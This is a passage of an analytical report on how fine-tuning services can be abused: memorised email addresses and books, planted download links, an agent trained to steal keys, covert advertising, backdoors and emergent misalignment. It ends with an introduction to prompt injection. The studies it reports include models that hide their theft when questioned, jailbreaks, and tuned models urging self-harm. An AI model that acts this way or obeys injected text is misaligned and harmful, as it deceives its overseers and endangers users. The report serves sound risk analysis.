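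The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that such misuse doesn't happen. A provider can report only the misuse it detects, and it chooses which cases to publish. Someone who receives a fraudulent email can't tell whether a tuned model wrote it, and the police usually can't either unless they seize the sender's accounts. A report may also describe a criminal's use of a company's models without specifying whether any of them was tuned. And companies have published so many reports that a relevant case could have gone unnoticed.

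But the silence does count for something. Suppose there have been N serious cases, and each independently had a probability q of becoming publicly known. The chance that none of them did is

(1 − q)^N.

If q, the chance that any one case comes to light, is 5%, which is a guess, there is about a 60% chance that ten cases would all stay hidden, but less than a 5% chance that sixty would. So a handful of cases could easily have gone unnoticed, but a large number probably couldn't have. If q is only 1%, however, even sixty cases would more likely than not all stay hidden. Nobody outside the providers has a good estimate of q, and a provider that doesn't monitor its tuned models wouldn't have one either.

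## Email addresses and books: people whose words are in the training data

AI companies train base models on large amounts of text, including private emails that have ended up online and novels that are still on sale. Most of the people who wrote this text, or whom it describes, have never dealt with the provider. They can still be harmed if a customer fine-tunes a model until it repeats their words or gives out their personal details.

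### Memorisation and extraction

A model has memorised a text when its weights store that text in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that a model may have memorised a text that nobody can extract. But researchers can't read a text directly from the weights, so they usually infer memorisation from extraction. They look for long passages because a model could produce a common phrase like "at the end of the day" without having memorised a particular text, but is very unlikely to reproduce a long passage from a novel by chance. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

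Chatbots rarely recite their training data, partly because developers train them to hold a conversation and to decline some requests. This training hides memorised text without deleting it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta has published both as a raw model and as a chatbot. On the paper's measure of how much of a book a model reproduces, which has its own problems, the raw model scored up to 92.0% and the chatbot between 10.5% and 24.5%. Fine-tuning the chatbot on Haruki Murakami's books in English raised its scores to between 49.7% and 80.3%, and even brought back text from two French novels.

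Another reason is forgetting, in which a model gets worse at what it learned earlier as training moves on to new material. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *The Janus Interface*, studied this in a small version of GPT-2, an old open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained it on pairs of names and email addresses, then on Wikipedia articles until it had largely forgotten the addresses, and finally on a small sample of the original pairs.

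At each stage, the researchers compared the model's internal signals with those from before it forgot, using pairs that weren't in the final sample and scoring similarity from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). After the Wikipedia training, the signals were still similar in most layers and differed mainly in the last one, which produces the output. Retraining on as little as 0.1% of the pairs restored most of the similarity. It seems the model had kept the associations between names and addresses but had stopped using them in its answers. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether this also happens in GPT-3.5, because its weights are secret.

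### Email addresses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Chen and colleagues also attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They used the Enron corpus, about 500,000 emails from employees of a failed American energy company. A federal regulator had made the emails public. After fine-tuning the model on the names and email addresses of ten people in the corpus, they asked it for the addresses of 1,000 others. The model got 699 right.

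They also tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, on the untuned GPT-3.5. It gave an address for 83.4% of the names, and every one was wrong. When they added five correct examples to the prompt, it answered almost every time but still gave no correct addresses. Without fine-tuning, the model made addresses up even when it didn't refuse.

The 699 probably overstates how much the model memorized. Many Enron addresses follow a pattern, such as jsmith@enron.com for John Smith, so a model that has learned the pattern can produce an address that wasn't in its training data, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. On the largest GPT-2 model, which they had trained on the corpus, the attack recovered 35.19% of 10,097 addresses but only 3.71% of the 3,283 that weren't at Enron. Assuming those 3,283 are among the 10,097, it recovered about half of the Enron addresses. They don't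 report the same split for GPT-3.5.

Guesswork may not explain everything, though. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 Enron addresses through Microsoft's Azure service. The model then gave an address for 98.2% of the names, but none were right. If seeing the pattern were enough, some should have been. Meta had tried to keep sites full of personal information out of Llama 2's training data, so it probably left out the Enron emails. But this Llama 2 model had only 7 billion parameters and may have been worse at spotting the pattern.

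In the GPT-4 experiment, Pelrine and colleagues trained the model on ten real email addresses, mostly of AI researchers, and on ten invented names for which the right answer was "I don't know". They then asked for the addresses of 20 AI researchers who weren't in the file. They could confirm that ten of the answers were correct, but eight of those were easy to guess because they combined the person's full name with a domain. Only two of the 20 answers are good evidence that GPT-4 had memorised an address. OpenAI's filter for GPT-4 had improved on the one for GPT-3.5, since it rejected two of the files that Chen and colleagues had used.

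These tests probably did little harm to the people in them. The Enron emails had been public for about twenty years, and AI researchers usually print their addresses on their papers. But a woman who has moved to get away from a violent ex-husband could be in danger if a model gives him her new address, and deleting the tuned model afterwards doesn't make the address secret again. Fine-tuning adds most to the danger when the address is no longer on the web, because otherwise he could look it up. Wrong answers can hurt people too, because someone who trusts a wrong address may harass a stranger. GPT-3.5 gave 301 wrong addresses in the Enron test.

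### When the customer's own file leaks

In the experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the customer is the attacker and the personal details come from data the provider collected. A tuned model can also leak the file the customer uploaded, in which case the customer may be one of the victims.

Sun, Zemour and colleagues (2023), in *Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on 149 Enron emails to write the body of an email from its subject line, as an office autocomplete tool might. They then tested the model as users who couldn't see the training emails. When they entered subject lines from those emails, the model produced 236 of the personal details in them, about 28% of the total. With new subject lines, it still produced 223, about 26%. An employee using such a tool to draft an unrelated email could therefore see personal details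 from a colleague's email.

A user would have had trouble telling which details were real. Only 13.16% of the details the model produced for the old subject lines matched the file, and only 5.71% for the new ones. (These figures are from the paper's table. Its text swaps them.) Sun and colleagues define personal details broadly. In a companion test, a model trained to sort emails into folders leaked a little over 250 details, but only 51 were names of people. The rest included the Houston Astrodome, 92 organisations, and some dates and dollar amounts.

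For the autocomplete tool, Sun and colleagues didn't subtract the details that GPT-3 would have produced without fine-tuning. Some of the leaked details may therefore have come from the base model, particularly if OpenAI had already trained it on the same public emails. With a company's private correspondence, it would be easier to tell which details came from fine-tuning.

| | Leak of the base model's training data | Leak of the customer's own file |
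|---|---|---|
| **Who put the text into training** | The provider | The customer |
| **Who extracts it** | The customer | Someone who uses the customer's product |
| **Who loses something** | People and authors whose words the provider collected | The customer, and the employees or clients named in its file |
| **Who could have left the text out** | The provider | The customer |

A hostile customer has no reason to extract its own training file, because it already has it. It could upload someone else's secrets and build a chatbot that reveals them, but posting them on a web page would be easier.

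### Eighty-one books

Liu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning would make models reproduce copyrighted books. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through their providers' services, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 through Tinker.

The researchers cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one at about half its length. They then fine-tuned the models to turn the summaries back into the original text. No model was tested on a book that was in its fine-tuning file. For 30 of the 81 test books, the file contained other works by the same author. For the other 51, by 32 authors, it contained only Murakami's books. For every excerpt of a test book, the researchers gave the model the summary, the author's name and a word count, and collected 100 answers.

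Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards it produced 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games* and 462 of *Twilight*, and the tuned DeepSeek model produced 452 of *A Game of Thrones*. These passages must have come from the models' original training, because they don't appear in Murakami's books. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels worked about as well in a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories worked much less well.

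The three models had mostly memorised the same books, and more popular books tended to score higher, so best-selling authors are probably the most exposed. All but one of the 81 books appear in at least one of two pirated collections, Books3 and Library Genesis. Liu and colleagues take this as circumstantial evidence that companies trained on full pirated copies, though people also post a lot of text from popular books online.

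An honest customer could cause the same behaviour. A company that sells writing software might well train a model to expand an outline into a chapter, and that model could put another author's sentences into its users' drafts. The prompt doesn't have to describe the passage the model reproduces. Of the passages longer than 20 words that GPT-4o reproduced, 39.9% came from a different part of the book than the one summarized in the prompt. A user who publishes such a draft could infringe copyright without knowing it.

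### What "85–90% of a book" means

The paper's best-known claim is that tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. This figure comes from a measure called book memorisation coverage:

coverage = (words of the book that fall inside at least one match) ÷ (all words in the book).

A match is a run of five or more words that appears in both the book and one of the model's answers. Liu and colleagues search the whole book for matches and pool the matches from all 100 answers to every summary.

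Suppose a book consists of these 20 words: "The ferry left at noon, and Ana stood by the rail with a grey coat folded neatly over one arm." One answer reads, "Ana stood by the rail, watching the gulls." Another reads, "She waited with a grey coat folded on her knees." The first shares five words in a row with the book, from "Ana" to "rail", and the second shares five, from "with" to "folded". Together they cover ten of the 20 words, so the coverage is 50%, although neither answer has more than five words of the book in a row.

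The summary may contain phrases from the book, so the measure removes any run of five words that also appears in the prompt. If the summary had included the words "Ana stood by the rail", only the five words about the coat would count, and coverage would fall to 25%.

On this measure, the untuned GPT-4o averaged 7.36%. The three tuned models averaged 35.24% when the fine-tuning file contained the same author's other books, and 48.54% when it contained only Murakami's. Results for individual books varied a great deal:

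| Book and tuned model | Coverage | Longest single passage, in words | Share of the book in passages of 50 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline*, GPT-4o | 91.9% | 394 | 68.9% |
| *Twilight*, GPT-4o | 85.9% | 462 | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 445 | 41.6% |
| *The Hunger Games*, GPT-4o | 79.2% | 467 | 43.6% |
| *The Client*, GPT-4o | 47.2% | 20 | Not reported |

Coverage of *The Client*, a John Grisham thriller, is nearly half, but the longest passage in any one answer is 20 words, which is shorter than the longest from the untuned GPT-4o.

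### Cooper's objections

Cooper, who has published several studies of memorisation, accepts that the passages of several hundred words are genuine extraction. He disputes the coverage figures, and he thinks readers take the long passages as support for them because the paper presents the two side by side.

He argues that five words are far too few, since a phrase that short can easily turn up by chance, and that thousands of weak matches don't add up to strong evidence. He counts 24 combinations of book and model, out of 243, that have coverage between 20% and 51% but no passage longer than 20 words.

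His other main objection is that the prompts may leak the text. Suppose the summary of the ferry scene says, "Ana, who has a grey coat, stood at the rail." A good model could easily turn that into "Ana stood by the rail" without having been trained on the book. The measure would count the phrase as memorised, because the summary doesn't contain those five words in that order. Cooper proposes running the whole procedure on books published after the model's training ended. The model can't have memorised those, so their scores would show how much of the coverage is false.

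He also complains that the paper doesn't break its matches down by length or include suitable controls. A version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* has such a breakdown and two controls for chance, so he was presumably reading a different version.

The breakdown mostly supports him. In the tests with Murakami-trained models, 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in passages of 50 words or more. Since average coverage was 48.54%, these long passages made up roughly 2.7% of a typical book (0.056 × 48.54%). With models trained on the same author's other books, they made up about 0.6%. But for a few books the extraction is real and extensive. More than two thirds of *Coraline* turned up in passages of at least 50 words, a stricter threshold than the usual minimum of 37.

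The controls are fairly good evidence that chance accounts for a noticeable part of the scores, but not for most of an average of 35% or 49%. Average coverage, based on shared five-word phrases, was 0.90% for two unrelated books and 11.10% when Liu and colleagues scored a book against a tuned model's answers about a different book.

The controls don't settle whether the prompts revealed some of the books' wording, because a summary of one book reveals nothing about the wording of another. Liu and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much a summary shared with its excerpt and how long the resulting match was. But they checked only the longest match for each excerpt, and Cooper suspects leakage in the shorter matches.

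Another of their experiments shows roughly how large the problem might be. GPT-4o fine-tuned on machine-written stories reached 19.4% coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale*, with no passage longer than 18 words. The Murakami-trained version reached 72.3%, with a passage of 425 words. Both worked from summaries of the same book, so leakage is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Cooper replies that training on real novels might make a model better at turning a summary into novel-like prose, which would also produce more short matches. That could explain some of the difference in coverage, but not the 425-word passage.

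So the high coverage figures are probably too high, though nobody has measured by how much. The share of a book that a model reproduces in long passages is a safer guide to what it has memorised. That share is large for a few bestsellers and small for most of the other books.

### Could the output replace the book?

Someone whose private email address leaks is harmed as soon as the wrong person reads it. An author whose sentences a chatbot reproduces may not have lost anything yet, because she loses a sale only if somebody uses the output instead of buying her book (lawyers call this market substitution).

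Extracting passages from a book the way Liu and colleagues did requires a copy of the book. The user needs it to write the summaries that go into the prompts, and then to pick out the matching passages and arrange them, because they are scattered among text that the model invented, possibly in the wrong order. The experiment is therefore a poor example of what Liu and colleagues suggest, which is that users could extract large parts of books with little effort, and they ask why anyone would then respect a paywall.

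It is also expensive. Cooper objects that the paper gives no costs, so he made an estimate for GPT-4o alone. The 81 books required about 810 million tokens of output and 600 million tokens of prompts. At OpenAI's prices of $15 and $3.75 per million tokens, that comes to

810 × $15 + 600 × $3.75 = $14,400,

or about $178 per book. OpenAI's discount for large batches would bring it down to around $142. A pirate could save money by asking for fewer than 100 answers per excerpt, but would get less of the book.

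Most authors probably lose almost no sales to extraction through a fine-tuning service, because readers have easier ways to get a free copy of a bestseller. They can use the pirated collections from which the AI companies allegedly got the books, or an open-weight model. Cooper and other colleagues extracted almost all of the first *Harry Potter* book, in order, from one such model, Llama 3.1 70B. The risk is greater for short texts that people pay for one at a time, such as poems or news articles, because a passage of 400 words could be most of the work. Researchers have extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles from a fine-tuned ChatGPT.

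Imitation may be a greater threat to an author than copying. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work, by some of the same researchers, in which models fine-tuned on an author's books produced high-quality new text in that author's style. A customer could sell novels written this way to the author's own readers, which could reduce her sales even if the model had memorised none of her text.

### Fair use and the provider's safeguards

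Extraction can hurt the provider even when the author is unharmed, because many authors are suing AI companies for training on their books. In the United States the companies rely on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors, including how much of the work the defendant copied (the third) and how the copying affects the market for the work (the fourth).

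Two federal courts accepted this defence for training in 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, though in *Bartz* the court refused to dismiss the claims over pirated copies and Anthropic later settled. According to Liu and colleagues, a key factor in both cases was that nobody had shown the models reproducing the plaintiffs' books. They also write in their abstract that courts have made favourable outcomes conditional on adequate safeguards, but their account of the two cases supports only the weaker claim that the judges had no evidence of copying in the output. How either judge would have ruled with such evidence is unknown. The judge in *Kadrey* also thought that a flood of competing AI-written books might count against fair use, but the plaintiffs hadn't proved that either.

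An older case, over Google's scanning of millions of books so that people could search them and see short snippets, deals with safeguards more directly. The authors who sued warned that hackers might steal the full copies. In 2015 an appeals court ruled for Google, calling its security impressive and the authors' fears hypothetical. It also acknowledged that copying for a good purpose could still harm an author if it exposed large parts of the book. The US Copyright Office applied similar reasoning to AI in a May 2025 report, concluding that the third fair use factor, the amount copied, weighs less heavily against a developer whose guardrails prevent infringing output.

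A tuned model is an awkward test of those guardrails because the provider can argue that the customer changed the model and that the public never uses the changed version. Cooper makes a similar point about the ChatGPT experiment. But the provider's own part in training and running the model weakens that argument, as it may in a product liability case.

Some safeguards survive fine-tuning. When the tuned Gemini began to reproduce a book, Google's service often returned an empty answer and a code that identified the title. Fine-tuning changes only the model, so it doesn't remove a filter that checks the output separately. But the filter was far from complete. *Sapiens* was one of the books it blocked, yet the tuned Gemini still produced 445 consecutive words of it.

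Memorised text may also create legal risk outside the United States. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images that an image generator's model was itself an infringing copy, because the model didn't store the pictures it had learned from. Liu and colleagues, who include a copyright scholar at Columbia Law School, think that proof that the model stored copies might have changed the result. If so, a company that trained its model in the United States could face lawsuits wherever it distributes the model. The risk is less clear for a hosted service, because the weights may never leave the provider's data centres.

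If a novelist fine-tunes a hosted model on Woolf and gets it to reproduce 400 words of her own book, she loses nothing, because she already has the text. Nobody else outside the provider is harmed either. The provider is worse off, because she now has evidence for a lawsuit. In 2023 OpenAI told the Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and her 400 words would be hard to reconcile with that. She may have broken the provider's usage policy to get them. But if the provider copied her book without permission, its legal trouble began with that copying, which she only revealed.

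The quality of her evidence matters to both sides. Cooper went public partly because people considering lawsuits had asked him about citing *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. If a court accepted a claim that a model had memorised 47% of a book, even though no answer contained more than 20 words of it in a row, the provider could have to pay for copying that nobody had proved. The figure could also hurt an author who relied on it, because the provider's experts could discredit it and make the court doubt the long passages too.

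## Malicious links and stolen secrets: the customer's own users

A customer who builds a product on a fine-tuned model can use the model to harm the product's users, who may lose money, passwords or control of their computers. Of the two experiments closest to such an attack, one used GPT-4 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the other used an open-weight model that the researchers trained and ran themselves.

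### A planted web address

Programmers often ask a language model for sample code and paste it into their own work. Code that downloads a file contains a web address, and whoever controls that address can choose what gets downloaded. Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 to write an address of their choice into such code. They took 35 coding questions whose answers contained web addresses and changed the addresses to point to a placeholder standing in for a malicious site. They then asked the tuned model for code and read its answers.

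The planted address appeared in three of four answers. One of the three answered a question from the training file, about downloading and unzipping a file in Python, so the model may simply have memorised it. The researchers then asked one new question three times, about the same task in the programming language C, and two of those answers contained the address. Three answers are too few to establish a rate. If the true rate were only 20%, a test of three would still produce two or more planted addresses about 10% of the time:

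3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

The paper also doesn't include untuned GPT-4's answers to the same questions. The placeholder had the kind of generic name often used in sample code, so untuned GPT-4 might occasionally have written it too. The experiment makes the attack plausible but provides little evidence of how reliable it would be.

Two of the three affected answers included advice to replace the address with that of the file the reader wanted. A programmer who ran the code before doing so would have downloaded whatever the attacker had left there, such as a virus. Pelrine and colleagues point out that a planted address could also receive data meant for someone else, and that people would easily overlook it if the model were editing a large project directly.

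People other than the programmer can also be harmed. A virus on a work computer can expose an employer's files, and if the code ends up in a finished app, it endangers everyone who installs the app, including people who have never used the model.

### An agent trained to steal

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, often including one that runs commands on a computer. Companies commonly keep passwords and API keys where their agents can read them. In *Model-as-a-Trojan* (October 2026), Haryati and Zychlinski of the security company JFrog tested whether someone could train a model to steal these secrets.

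Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight Chinese model with 8 billion parameters, for about three hours on one Apple computer. At the start of a conversation, if the model could run commands, it was supposed to send the attacker a secret, in this case a fake key the researchers had planted, and then answer the user's question as usual.

The tests covered 45 combinations of software format and operating conditions. In 25, the theft was possible, and the model attempted it every time. In the other 20, something the theft required was missing, such as the secret or the network connection, and the model either failed quietly or did nothing. Another test blocked almost all network traffic, but the secret still got out in five of six trials. A stricter filter, which allowed only approved destinations, stopped the leak.

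Haryati and Zychlinski also told the model not to run commands, but it still attempted the theft in all 20 trials. When they asked what it had done, it did not disclose the attempt in ten trials. The original Qwen model never attempted the theft in 24 trials, so the training caused the behavior.

The immediate victim would be the person or company running the agent. With real keys, a thief could run up bills on the victim's accounts or read the records of the victim's customers. The study covers only one small model, one secret and six opening messages, so the perfect scores may not hold under more varied use.

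It also has limited relevance to hosted services. Haryati and Zychlinski mention a fine-tuning service as one way to deliver such a model, but in their scenario the victim runs the weights. With a hosted model, the customer's product would have to carry out the model's commands on the user's computer. A customer who has persuaded people to install that product could write the theft into its ordinary code without tampering with the model.

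### Why users are exposed

A downstream user can't see the training data and may not know that the model was fine-tuned. They also may not know which model is in the product, as with the FoloToy bear. The provider has the training file but no direct contact with the user, who can do little except stop using the product.

Many people will trust a product because it works, or because it advertises a well-known model. The customer can use that trust to get secrets from them without attacking their computers. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports experiments in which chatbots designed to draw out personal details obtained significantly more of them than ordinary chatbots did. Larger models seemed to extract more, with little change in how users saw them.

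Users get little warning from ordinary use either. Haryati and Zychlinski gave their model six general tasks and six coding tasks, and it completed all 12, while the original model completed 11. The theft depended on tools, so someone who tried the model as a chatbot without them would have seen nothing wrong.

### Covert advertising and its five groups of victims

A less dramatic way to exploit users is to slip advertising into answers they take to be impartial. *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents*, published by Guo and colleagues in August 2025, describes this attack and lists five groups of victims. In the paper, the attacker is either a reseller who tampers with the questions and answers passing between users and a hosted model, or someone who tampers with an open-weight model and publishes the result. Not all five groups exist when a hostile customer fine-tunes a hosted model instead.

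| Victims listed by Guo and colleagues | What they lose | Do they exist when a customer tunes a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the AI service | Money and sound information, if they act on biased advice | Yes |
| Companies that run hosted models | Reputation and income, with a risk of lawsuits | Yes, particularly if the product advertises the provider's name |
| Owners of open-weight models | Reputation, if people blame the original for a tampered copy | Only if the base model is open-weight, like the Llama models on Amazon Bedrock |
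| Sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face | Reputation, with a risk of legal liability | No, unless the customer can download the tuned model and publish it, as Tinker allows |
| Resellers that offer several companies' models | Reputation and income, if hackers take over their servers | Only if an honest reseller passes on the tuned model |

With a closed model such as GPT-4o, the harm usually falls on the users and the provider, but people outside the transaction can be harmed too. One of the sample answers that Guo and colleagues planted blamed poverty on "inferior races", which insults people who may never see it. An advert for a worthless diet pill takes business from honest sellers as well as money from the buyer.

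The evidence that the attack works is fairly weak. The researchers got Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 to give planted answers, including that the capital of Australia is Tokyo, by adding text to the user's question, without any fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned three open-weight models, Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Phi-3, in about an hour on a home graphics card. These models reproduced almost all of the planted answers, which shows that they had learned the training file but not that they would work an advert into a conversation on a new subject.

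Guo and colleagues say they first noticed the attack in underground markets, where people were distributing models that steered users to gambling sites. They don't say how many such models they found, and the source they cite appears from its title to be about a demonstration of fake news. Covert advertising may well be happening, since the motive is obvious, but their paper doesn't establish how common it is.

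### Does a hostile operator need fine-tuning?

An operator who wants to deceive users has easier methods than training a model, such as writing a deceptive system prompt, the instructions a product sends along with each user's message. In a test without fine-tuning, Pelrine and colleagues gave a GPT-4 assistant the Wikipedia article on Hillary Clinton and a system prompt telling it to misrepresent her. The assistant stressed to a user who believed in climate change that Clinton didn't, and told a user who called it a hoax that she considered it a serious problem. It cited the same pipeline dispute as evidence for both claims.

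That is arguably a more versatile deception than the Clinton chatbot Pelrine and colleagues made by fine-tuning, because the assistant adapted the lie to the user. They published conversations rather than a success rate, so the reliability of the two methods can't be compared.

The operator can also alter the product's software. A few lines of code could change a link in the model's answer before the user sees it, so the operator would not need to train or instruct the model to change it.

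| | Fine-tuning | System prompt | Altered software |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concealment from users** | The weights contain no instruction that anyone can read, so users have to catch the behaviour itself | Users may get the model to repeat its instructions | Users see only the altered answer, though an expert might find the change in an app on their own device |
| **Persistence** | Lasts until the provider removes the tuned model or retires its base model | Lasts until the operator rewrites the prompt, which takes seconds | Lasts until the operator changes the code, and can survive a move to another provider |
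| **What the provider can see** | The training file, and the requests and answers that pass through its computers | The prompt itself, with every request, and the answers | Only the original answer, if the change comes afterwards |

System prompts are probably the hardest of the three to keep secret. Pelrine and colleagues found that GPT-4 assistants readily gave users a full list of the functions their developer had connected them to, and leaking a prompt full of instructions to lie would be far more embarrassing. The provider would also receive those instructions in plain words each time someone used the product.

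An attack made through fine-tuning leaves less to find in each request than one made through the prompt, and it is harder to override. Guo and colleagues wrote an instruction telling a model to ignore any orders to insert adverts. They report, without giving figures, that it worked against adverts added through the prompt but not against altered weights. The 20 failed attempts to restrain the Qwen model are consistent with this. Haryati and Zychlinski therefore regard an attack in the weights as worse than one in a prompt. They add that no single company can fix it, which is true of downloaded models but not of hosted ones.

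For a hostile operator, though, altering the software is better than fine-tuning in most ways. It is cheaper and more reliable, and the provider may never see the change. The objection is therefore mostly right. Fine-tuning can still help if the model refuses to follow a malicious prompt, or if the deception needs judgement that a few lines of code can't supply. But for something as simple as planting a link, a competent programmer could do nearly as much without the service, and most of the harm to users would happen anyway.

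### A contractor who deceives the client

The objection is much weaker when the attacker doesn't run the product. Suppose a clinic hires a contractor to tune a model that answers patients' questions, and a supplement company is secretly paying the contractor to have its pills recommended. The clinic writes the system prompt and controls the software, so after handing over the work, the contractor can influence the answers only through the tuned model. The contractor is much like the dishonest trainer in *BadNets*, except that the contractor supplies the examples and the provider's computers do the training.

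The clinic and its patients are both victims here, and the patients will blame the clinic for the advice. If the provider notices the adverts first, it may close the clinic's account, since the clinic is the customer on record. A hostile operator would also lose its account, but in that case the penalty would be deserved.

No well-documented experiment covers this exact arrangement. The nearest is in *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025), which studies a dishonest supplier of open-weight models. The supplier publishes a model that behaves normally until an unsuspecting client fine-tunes it on harmless data, after which it starts inserting adverts.

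They tested two small models, each on four common training sets. Before the client's fine-tuning, both mentioned the advertised product in 0.3% of answers. Afterwards, depending on the client's data, Microsoft's Phi-2 mentioned it in 0.6% to 65.3% of answers, and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B in 0.1% to 48.3%. The lowest figure for each model came from the same general-purpose training set, so a client who used it would hardly have noticed a difference.

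The tampering also made the models somewhat worse. The tampered Phi-2 scored 35.4% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 39.9% for a clean version, and a careful client might have noticed the difference. The attack requires the client to start from the attacker's model. Customers of a hosted service normally start from the provider's model, which prevents this attack but not tampering by a contractor who writes the training file.

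A contractor's client, unlike the patients, has a way to check the training data. It can insist on getting the training file and run the job in its own account, which protects it to some extent, but it still has to find the bad examples. If 50 of 10,000 examples are bad and the client reads 100 at random, it has about a 60% chance of missing all of them (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61).

### When sabotage spreads

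In the cases so far, the attacker chose what the tuned model did wrong, but attackers may not always have this control. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the model gave users code with security flaws and never warned them. The tuned model also behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming. It praised dictators and recommended crimes, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

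Nadaf reports a rate of misaligned answers of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, and 6% on 48 questions that they fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team picked the eight after seeing the results, because they showed interesting behaviour. The 6% is therefore the fairer figure. Another model usually rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how well the answer accords with human interests) and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment but is still coherent.

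The flawed code alone doesn't seem to have caused the broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained one comparison model on secure code and another on the same flawed code, but with examples in which the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The researchers suspected that the misalignment came from the apparent malice of giving people dangerous code without telling them.

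This could be a serious problem for a saboteur who tunes a coding assistant to plant flaws, because the saboteur wants everything else about it to seem normal. If 6% of answers were misaligned, a user who asked 20 unrelated questions would have only a 29% chance of seeing none (0.94²⁰). The real chance would probably be higher, because the test questions invite bad answers more than everyday ones do. The spread could also do harm that the saboteur never intended. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, mention answers that told users to electrocute themselves.

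The malicious-link and stolen-secret experiments don't show whether their models had this problem. Pelrine and colleagues report only whether the planted address appeared. Haryati and Zychlinski tested performance on ordinary tasks with right and wrong answers, which could easily miss a change in how a model answers open-ended questions.

### What later studies found

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment in 2026 and found the effect again in GPT-4o. They also tested 12 open-weight models, comparing a version of each tuned on insecure code with one tuned on secure code. The insecure-code version was much worse in both training runs for only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and a Qwen3 model (235 billion), and in one run for three others.

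Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the open-weight models during training. The models had usually learned to write insecure code before they began to misbehave elsewhere. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They rightly present this as good news for honest developers. But the task was writing insecure code, so a saboteur can also use early stopping to get a model that writes insecure code without misbehaving elsewhere.

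Nadaf's experiments on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model are harder to reconcile with that. Nadaf identified a pattern of internal activity linked to reckless personas and blocked it throughout training. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the two seem to have been closely connected in that model. These results come from a single model, however, and stopping training early is a different intervention that may separate behaviours that blocking can't.

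Other work from 2026 casts doubt on how stable the effect is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models seemed to recover after only a few good examples, until the researchers evened out the answer lengths in the training data. The models could then go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. By contrast, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (2026) warns that the effect gives bad actors "an easy path" to a broadly misaligned model. That may be true for someone who wants a model to be as bad as possible, but the ten open-weight models that didn't consistently show the effect suggest that training on insecure code won't always cause broad misalignment.

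The kind of bad data used in training also affects how a model misbehaves. In November 2026 Domingues and colleagues published a benchmark of 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They applied it to eight open-weight models and 13 training sets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could misbehave in different ways. They also cite earlier work in which training on insecure code tended to produce models that sought control or violated privacy, while training on incorrect advice led to directly harmful recommendations. Users of two sabotaged products with the same 6% rate could therefore face different dangers. Researchers still disagree about why the effects of such training spread at all.

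The most worrying evidence for users of a coding product comes from *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, the tuned models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when they added a system prompt with instructions to format the answer as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3% for models trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for those trained on 90%.

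The questions still had nothing to do with programming, but something that merely looked like the training data was enough to bring the behaviour back. In this experiment, the sabotage had spread to new subjects but stayed mostly within settings like the one in training. A provider that tested the model with everyday questions would have found almost nothing wrong, while a programmer using it inside a coding tool would be in roughly the setting where it misbehaved most.

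## Other customers of the same provider, and their users

A hostile customer can also harm people through the fine-tuning service itself, even if nobody queries the tuned model. Researchers have demonstrated two ways to do this on Google's platforms. In one, they used the figures that the service reports during training to write better attacks on the base model, which other companies' products also use. In the other, they exploited flaws in the software around the models to copy or replace models they weren't authorized to access.

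### Training figures and prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in text that another person's AI assistant will read. For example, an attacker might email a stranger a message containing an order to forward the stranger's other emails. If the stranger asks an assistant to summarise the message, the assistant may obey the order, because a language model receives the user's request and the email as one stretch of text and can confuse the two.

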